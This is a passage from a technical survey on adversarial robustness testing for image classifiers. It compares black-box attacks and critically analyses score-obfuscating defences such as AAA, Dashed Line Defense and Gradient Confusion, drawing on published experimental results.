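A tester should run several attacks that need different kinds of smoothness and count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. The measured accuracy can then be much lower than under the best single attack. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but succeed on different images, together they leave 0%. Repeating one attack helps for the same reason, especially on a jagged function, where each run succeeds partly by chance. Tramèr and colleagues say that repeats can often lower accuracy by 10% or more.

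Andriushchenko and colleagues compared several attacks on networks with masked gradients. One was the adversarially trained MNIST network on which SimBA did badly, again with L2 changes of up to 2.5. The others used logit pairing, which trains a network to give different images similar logits, or logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. The figures are accuracy under attack:

| Network | PGD, one run | PGD, many runs | Bandit attack | SignHunter | Square Attack |
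|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 37.3% | 65.7% | 2.6% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% | 7.2% |

A tester who used only one run of PGD would have called all three MNIST networks fairly robust. Square Attack showed in a single run that they were not, while PGD needed 10,000 runs to show this for the logit-pairing and logit-squeezing versions. But PGD with 100 runs was the strongest attack on the CIFAR-10 network, so no single attack is enough to test robustness. SignHunter's 94.9% reflects a limitation of its L2 version, which tries only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount.

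Label-only attacks are useful when a defence distorts the scores. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a student network with the same architecture as its teacher, then flattens the student's scores by lowering the temperature to 1. Suppose the training temperature was 20 and the student learned to give the correct class a probability of 73% in a two-class problem. The logits are then 20 apart, and at a temperature of 1 the wrong class has a probability of about 0.000000002. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to that number, so it almost vanishes. The most likely class is the same at either temperature, so the decision boundary doesn't move.

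According to Brendel and colleagues, gradient attacks initially succeeded on only 0.5% of images against defensive distillation, but on almost 100% when later researchers applied them to the logits. Brendel and colleagues ran their Boundary Attack using only the predicted class. They report the median squared change per input number, which corresponds to these L2 lengths:

| Dataset | Undistilled network | Distilled network |
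|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

They call the perturbations "fairly similar", which is true for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbation was about 50% longer. The distilled network's boundary may have been slightly farther away there, or the attack may have been further from finishing. Either way, a change of 0.20 is small, and FGSM found nothing on either distilled network.

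The tester should also increase the probe radius and the query budget separately. If a score-based attack fails with a probe radius of 0.001 but succeeds with 0.03 at the same perturbation limit, roughness at short distances hid the slope. A larger query budget shows whether an attack stopped too soon. In a comparison on a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image before it converged, while DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes. A label-only test that stops after a few thousand queries can greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary.

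Transferred examples are most informative when they come from a smoother version of the same network, as with the full-precision originals of 8-bit networks. For k-WTA, Tramèr and colleagues suggest using a network with a larger γ, which has smaller jumps. The gradual training method produces such networks along the way, so a defender could save one to test the final version. Sometimes the tester can remove the part that hides the slope. Another defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs, which changes nothing mathematically but makes the computed gradients unstable, and the defence failed once that step was removed.

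## Can a defender roughen only the scores it returns?

A company that runs a classifier as an online service can interfere with an attacker's search without changing the network. It can add noise to each image before classifying it, or alter the scores before returning them. A defence that never changes the predicted class leaves the decision boundary where it is, so it can only make misclassified inputs harder to find.

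### Three ways to randomise a reply

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation ν to every pixel value in each queried image. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the probabilities instead, but only when the highest probability is below a threshold θ. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a single random factor, redrawn for each query.

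The table shows the outputs of a two-class classifier. F is the difference between the two probabilities and has a slope of 1. Input noise uses ν = 0.02, Boundary Defense uses θ = 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and logit scaling uses a factor between 0.5 and 10. The ± values are one standard deviation.

| True margin F | Input noise | Boundary Defense | Random logit scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
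| 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.27 to 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.02 | 0.3 ± 0.14 | 0.15 to 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1 ± 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.76 |

None of these defences adds roughness that stays the same when a query is repeated. With input noise, the average reply is a blurred version of F, which is smoother than F. With logit scaling, the average reply still falls whenever the true margin falls. An attacker who could see these averages would therefore have a slope to follow.

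Only logit scaling always keeps the predicted class. Input noise can change the class, and with ν = 0.02 this noise lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 74.9% to 73.0% on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

### What averaging costs the attacker

If an attacker sends the same query m times and averages the replies, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √m, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

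Suppose each reply has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and every proposed change to the image is equally likely to lower or raise F by 0.005. The attacker queries the old and new images m times each and keeps the change if the new image's average is lower.

| Repeats m | Noise in the difference | Correct decisions | Comparisons in 10,000 queries | Expected total fall in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
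| 1 | 0.014 | 64% | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 76% | 1,250 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0035 | 92% | 312 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 99.98% | 50 | 0.1 |

Averaging repeated queries makes each decision more reliable but slows the search, because the attacker makes far fewer decisions with the same number of queries. An attack that adds up many random directions, such as NES, faces the same trade-off. Querying a new direction averages out the noise just as well as repeating an old one, and also provides new information about the gradient.

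Averaging is more useful to an attack that remembers the lowest score it has seen. One lucky reply can then block many real improvements. This may be why averaging helped Square Attack so much in Qin and colleagues' tests. They gave every attack 10,000 queries, however many repeats it used, and set ν to 0.02. The table shows how often the attacks failed:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, m = 1 | CIFAR-10, m = 10 | ImageNet, m = 1 | ImageNet, m = 10 |
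|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Bandit attack | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |

When NES had ten times the budget for ten repeats, its failure rate fell to 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on ImageNet.

A longer probe can help the attacker more than averaging. If F is nearly linear and the attack changes each pixel value by about μ, a one-sided estimate of the slope needs 1 + 2(ν/μ)² times as many queries as it would without the defence. With ν = 0.02, that is 801 times as many when μ = 0.001, the value NES used in the table, but 3 times when μ = 0.02. When Qin and colleagues tuned both μ and m to suit the attacker, NES failed on 5% of images against a CIFAR-10 network and 24.5% against the ResNet-50.

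The attacker can lengthen its probes only as far as the network's smoothness allows. On ImageNet, increasing the probe length μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%, because the longer probes gave a less accurate gradient estimate. Input noise should therefore protect a rough network better than a smooth one, although Qin and colleagues didn't test this directly.

Qin and colleagues also argue that averaging has only a limited effect, because one term in their proved bound on the attacker's error remains even with infinitely many repeats. But averaging infinitely many replies removes all the noise and gives the blurred function, so that term must come from the method of proof. Fu and colleagues also object that Qin and colleagues prove upper bounds on the attacker's error but no lower bounds.

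Adding noise to an adversarially trained network gave better results. With ν = 0.05, Square Attack's failure rate rose from 49.9% to 73.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.9% to 38.6% on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet.

### Noise near the boundary

Boundary Defense adds noise where attackers most need accurate replies. For example, if GenAttack's target class has a probability of 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 46% of replies fall below zero, and the service reports them as zero. The differences between images' scores are then almost entirely noise, which children don't inherit. GenAttack's success rate fell from 98.8% to 0% on CIFAR-10 with θ = 0.5, and from 100% to 0% on ImageNet with θ = 0.1.

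The ImageNet result is surprising because if two classes share nearly all the probability, each has almost 0.5 at the boundary between them, so a threshold of 0.1 or even 0.3 never triggers the noise. The defence works only if the attack passes through images for which many classes share the probability. This is more likely in a targeted attack, and the untargeted results were indeed weaker. On ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded on 38% of images with θ = 0.3, 30% with θ = 0.4 and 15% with θ = 0.6. SimBA succeeded on 96% with θ = 0.3 and on none with θ = 0.4.

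Boundary Defense also affects label-only attacks, because its noise can change the predicted class. With θ = 0.3, the targeted success rates of three such attacks (HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT) fell from 100% to 0% on 100 ImageNet images. With θ = 0.1, HopSkipJump still succeeded on 34% of the images.

Aithal and Li also tested attackers who adapted to the defence by raising the query budget from 10,000 to as many as 10 billion or by changing the step size. With the larger budgets, attacks still succeeded at most 12% of the time, and the step size made little difference. Neither test covered the obvious response of repeating each query.

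An attacker should be able to identify the top class despite the noise by repeating the query. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.25 and 999 others share the rest equally. With noise on all 1,000 values, the service returns the top class about 24% of the time and each of the others less than 0.1% of the time. In 20 replies, the top class would appear about five times, and hardly any other class would appear twice. The attacker would need more repeats when two classes are nearly tied.

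An honest user who submitted an image like this would usually get a random label. The classifier is this uncertain about few images, so with θ = 0.3, accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. With θ above 0.6, it fell by close to 5 points.

### Random scaling leaves ratios unchanged

Averaging repeated queries removes the effect of a random logit factor slowly. If the factor is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 10, its standard deviation is about half its mean. To detect a 1% change in the gap between two logits, an attacker would need about 5,500 queries per image just to reduce the noise to the size of the change.

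An attacker who receives precise probabilities for at least three classes needs only one query per image. Suppose the logits are 4, 3 and 0. The first logit exceeds the second by 1 and the third by 4, so the ratio of the gaps is 0.25. The attacker can compute the same ratio from the differences between the log probabilities, because the random factor cancels. The ratio reaches zero at the boundary between the first two classes, so an attack can lower it instead of the margin. Rounding the probabilities would make this harder, because a large factor pushes the smaller ones towards zero.

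### Reversing the slope of the scores

Averaging repeated queries does not help an attacker against a defence that always returns the same scores for the same image. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a defence, usually abbreviated AAA. It makes the reported margin rise along most of the path where the true margin falls.

AAA works with F as the gap between the top two logits, and divides its possible values into intervals of length τ. If c is the centre of the interval that contains F, the linear version reports

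c − α(F − c)

With α = 1 and τ = 6, a true margin of 5 becomes 1, and a true margin of 1 becomes 5. When the true margin drops from 6.1 to 5.9, it enters a new interval and the reported margin falls from 11.9 to 0.1. Apart from these jumps, the surface is as smooth as the original but slopes in the opposite direction.

A second version has no jumps. With τ = 6 and α = 0.7, it reports F + 4.2 sin(πF/3). The table compares both versions with Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues designed later:

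| True margin F | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 5.3 or 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 4.6 or 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 or 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 3.2 or 1.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.5 or 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 or 1.8 |

AAA also tries to keep the confidence accurate. It adjusts the logits in 100 small steps to reduce

|margin − target margin| + β × |confidence − calibrated confidence|

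The confidence is the probability of the top class. Temperature scaling calibrates it by dividing all the logits by a constant chosen so that confidences match actual accuracy. Returning a calibrated confidence can conflict with setting a chosen gap between the top two logits, because the confidence limits that gap. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.9, the other nine classes share 0.1, so the gap must be between 2.2 and 4.4. With two classes, the confidence determines the gap completely.

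Chen and colleagues tested the linear version on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| Input noise | 91.1% | 60.8% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.3% | 67.4% |
| AAA, linear | 94.8% | 81.4% | 80.6% |

The attack's last 2,400 queries lowered the AAA network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, although nearly every image had misclassified inputs within the limit. QueryNet, which trains substitute models on the network's replies, reduced its accuracy to 49.6%.

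In a further test, two attackers who knew about the reversal had 100 queries each. One searched in both directions and reduced the linear version's accuracy from 81.4% to 62.9%. The other always moved towards higher reported margins and reduced it to 57.3%. The sine version's accuracy stayed above 76% against both.

### How alternating directions beats the sine curve

Fu and colleagues found a better response, which is to switch between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever the search stalls. Suppose an attacker starts at a true margin of 5 on the sine curve. Lowering the reported margin leads to a true margin of about 4.3, where the reported margin is 0.2 and any small change raises it. If the attacker then raises the reported margin, the search can reach a true margin of about 1.7, where the reported margin peaks at 5.8. Lowering it again leads to the decision boundary.

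Fu and colleagues built Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, to resist this tactic. Let b be the lower end of the interval that contains F, and let r = F − b. The defence reports one of two values:

- upper value: b + hτ + (1 − h)r
- lower value: b + hτ − hr

With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, it switches between the two every time F changes by 0.12, so the curve has about 50 jumps in each interval. This defence therefore makes the curve rough as well as giving it a misleading slope.

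A true margin of 3 is reported as 3.9. If the attacker lowers the true margin to 2.85, the reported value drops to 0.945 and the attacker accepts the change. But every smaller positive margin is reported as more than 0.945, so the search is stuck unless a single change causes a misclassification. An attacker who tries to raise the reported value instead gets stuck in a similar way on the upper branch.

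The tests used Square Attack with 2,500 queries and L-infinity changes of up to 0.05. "Explore" accepts half of all changes that look worse. Simulated annealing accepts such changes with a probability that falls over time. The figures show the share of 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 still got right:

| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Input noise, ν = 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
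|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternating directions | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Explore | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Input noise lowered accuracy on these images to 95.8%, while the other defences left it at 100%. On two other networks, Dashed Line Defense's worst results were 66.3% and 81.4%, both under simulated annealing.

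Fu and colleagues present this worst case as evidence of strong protection against adaptive attackers, but simulated annealing did almost as badly with no defence, leaving 58.1% of images correctly classified. At its starting temperature, it accepts a rise of 6 in the reported margin 79% of the time, so it makes little use of the scores. The result shows only that Dashed Line Defense can't stop a nearly random search, and a well-designed adaptive attack might do better.

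An attacker who knows τ and h can invert the formula. Within an interval, the upper branch always gives values above b + hτ and the lower branch gives values below it, so the attacker can tell from a single reply which branch produced it and solve for F. With the settings above, a reported margin of 0.945 is below 1.8, so r = (1.8 − 0.945)/0.3 = 2.85, the true margin. None of the four tactics uses this method. An attacker who doesn't know τ and h could probably estimate them from replies along a line between two images.

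Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's success for a version of the defence that chooses the upper value at random with probability p. The proof assumes that the attacker never accepts a higher reported margin and that the true margin starts at τ or more. If no step changes the true margin by more than ε, the chance of success is at most p raised to the power (τ − ε)/ε, with the exponent rounded down, even with unlimited queries. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, the limit is 0.05% when ε = 0.5 but 25% when ε = 2, so Square Attack's large early changes weaken the guarantee.

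They don't recommend the random version, because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear and then follow the upper one. They say this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but the two values are then equally likely, so the average is only three.

### Gradient Confusion Defense

The AAA and Dashed Line curves depend only on the true margin. Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri and colleagues presented in October 2026, also considers how the scores change with the image. Let f be the difference between the top two probabilities and f̃ the difference that the attacker sees. For each query, the defence looks for a reply ỹ that solves

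minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, subject to ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ ≤ ξ

Here ŷ is the original list of probabilities, and ‖ŷ − ỹ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to it. The inner product in the objective is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The reply ỹ must also be a valid list of probabilities with the same top class as ŷ. The experiments used ξ = 0.5.

The problem is circular, because f̃ depends on how the reply changes from one image to the next, and the defence hasn't yet computed those replies. Javeri and colleagues assume the altered logits change with the image in the same way as the original ones. They calculate a target direction from the network's derivatives, then use a standard optimiser to find probabilities that match it as closely as possible. On ImageNet, they alter only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling, and the defence adds about 15% to the running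 time.

With only two classes, the defence's formula can't reverse the gradient. ∇f̃ is ∇f multiplied by a positive number, so the defence can change the gradient's length but not its direction.

There is no single reply curve, because two images with the same true margin can get different replies. If the distortion limit held exactly, the reply would lie within a band:

| True margin f | Lowest possible reply | Highest possible reply |
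|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

In practice, the limit didn't hold. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the total change averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25. The excess may come from the steps after the optimisation, which rescale the probabilities and restore the top class if necessary.

The next table shows attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 queries. "Output noise" is a version of Boundary Defense that adds noise to the logits.

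| Defence | Square Attack, L-infinity | Square Attack, L2 | SignHunter | Bandit attack, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Input noise | 80.5% | 24.9% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Output noise | 64.1% | 21.0% | 38.8% | 47.7% |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 12.8% | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| AAA, sine | 43.4% | 9.8% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 4.2% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

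Gradient Confusion did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Input noise cost 1 percentage point, output noise 0.6 and AAA 0.1.

The ImageNet results were more mixed. On a ResNet-50, Gradient Confusion held SignHunter to a 20.2% success rate and the L-infinity bandit attack to 35.7%, the lowest rates of any defence, but AAA did best against the L-infinity Square Attack. On a vision transformer, the Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images with Gradient Confusion, 26.7% with AAA and 97.9% without a defence.

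The adaptive tests on the vision transformer are weak evidence that Gradient Confusion is robust. Averaging ten replies succeeded on 24.0% of images, and Pendulum, an attack that reverses direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.1%. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, at 33.8%. Gradient Confusion is deterministic, so repeating a query returns the same reply and averaging ten of them wastes 90% of the query budget. Averaging over nearby images, which worked against k-winners-take-all, would be a better test. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against other defences, Pendulum on 40.5% of images against AAA and averaging on 36.2% against random logit scaling.

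### Does Gradient Confusion provably slow attacks?

Javeri and colleagues say that their defence "provably slows" attacks based on gradient estimation. Their theorem describes a service that gives the true scores with probability p and the altered ones otherwise. After T steps,

p × G + (1 − p) × A ≤ C/√T

G is the average squared length of the true gradient at the points the attack visits, A is the average inner product between the true and exposed gradients, and C is a constant that depends on p and the two functions. A small G means the search has nearly reached a flat point.

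Javeri and colleagues reason that a negative A raises the limit on G, so the attacker needs more steps. That doesn't follow, because a higher upper limit doesn't mean a slower attack, as with Square Attack's convergence bound. For example, if p = 0.5 and C/√T = 0.01, G is at most 0.02 when A is 0 and at most 1.02 when A is −1, but it could be 0.0001 in both cases. The actual defence always alters the scores, so p = 0 and G disappears from the inequality.

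Their measurements also suggest that A is usually positive. On ImageNet, the angles between the true and exposed gradients range from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°, and the inner product is negative only when the angle exceeds 90°. At 50°, a small step down the exposed slope still lowers the true margin.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that random search accepts a bad step or rejects a good one. For the actual defence, the bound is the angle divided by 180°, minus a correction for curvature. At 50°, the bound is 28% before the correction. For a small colour image and steps that change each of its numbers by about 0.001, the correction cancels the whole 28% unless the ratio of L to the gradient's length, summed over the true and exposed functions, is below about 0.23. ReLU networks have no finite L, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

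Even a 28% error rate wouldn't slow the search much, because most errors occur on steps that barely change the true margin. If the returned score and the true margin are both linear, the expected progress per query is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. At 50° the attacker needs about 1.6 times as many queries, and at 27°, a typical average in the CIFAR-10 measurements, only 1.1 times as many.

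That is far too little to explain why Square Attack's L-infinity success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. The query counts suggest another cause. Successful attacks took 112 queries on average without the defence but only 11 with it, so most successes came almost immediately and the search then seems to have stalled. Traps like those in Dashed Line Defense would produce this pattern, but a smooth surface with a slightly wrong slope would not. Javeri and colleagues designed the defence to mislead. Its replies may also be rough, since each one comes from a separate optimisation, but they didn't measure roughness.

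### Attackers who ignore the scores, and users who need them

AAA, Dashed Line Defense, random logit scaling and Gradient Confusion leave the labels essentially unchanged, so they give no protection against label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues argue that such attacks need too many queries to matter, and tested one, RamBo, on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. Its results should apply equally to the network with AAA, because the labels are almost identical. Both attacks had 2,500 queries:

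| L2 limit | Accuracy under RamBo, labels only | Accuracy with AAA under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| 2.0 | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| 2.5 | 10.4% | 63.5% |

An attacker facing AAA would do much better using only the labels at the largest limit, but would do better using the scores at the smallest limit, even though they are misleading.

Changing the scores can mislead honest users who rely on them to decide when a person should check the answer. With two classes, Dashed Line Defense can turn a true margin of 0.1, or 52% confidence, into a reported confidence of 87%, and can reduce a true confidence of 99% to 57%. Gradient Confusion's average change of 0.58 is equivalent to moving 29% of the total probability from some classes to others. Javeri and colleagues measured whether the top class stayed the same, but not whether the confidences remained accurate.

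AAA did better on this point, reducing the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. But the comparison network had no temperature scaling, so the scaling may account for some or all of the improvement. An average can also hide large errors on individual images.

If users don't need accurate confidences, a simpler option is to return only the label. This stops every attack that depends on scores, without noise, extra computation or a curve for the attacker to decode.
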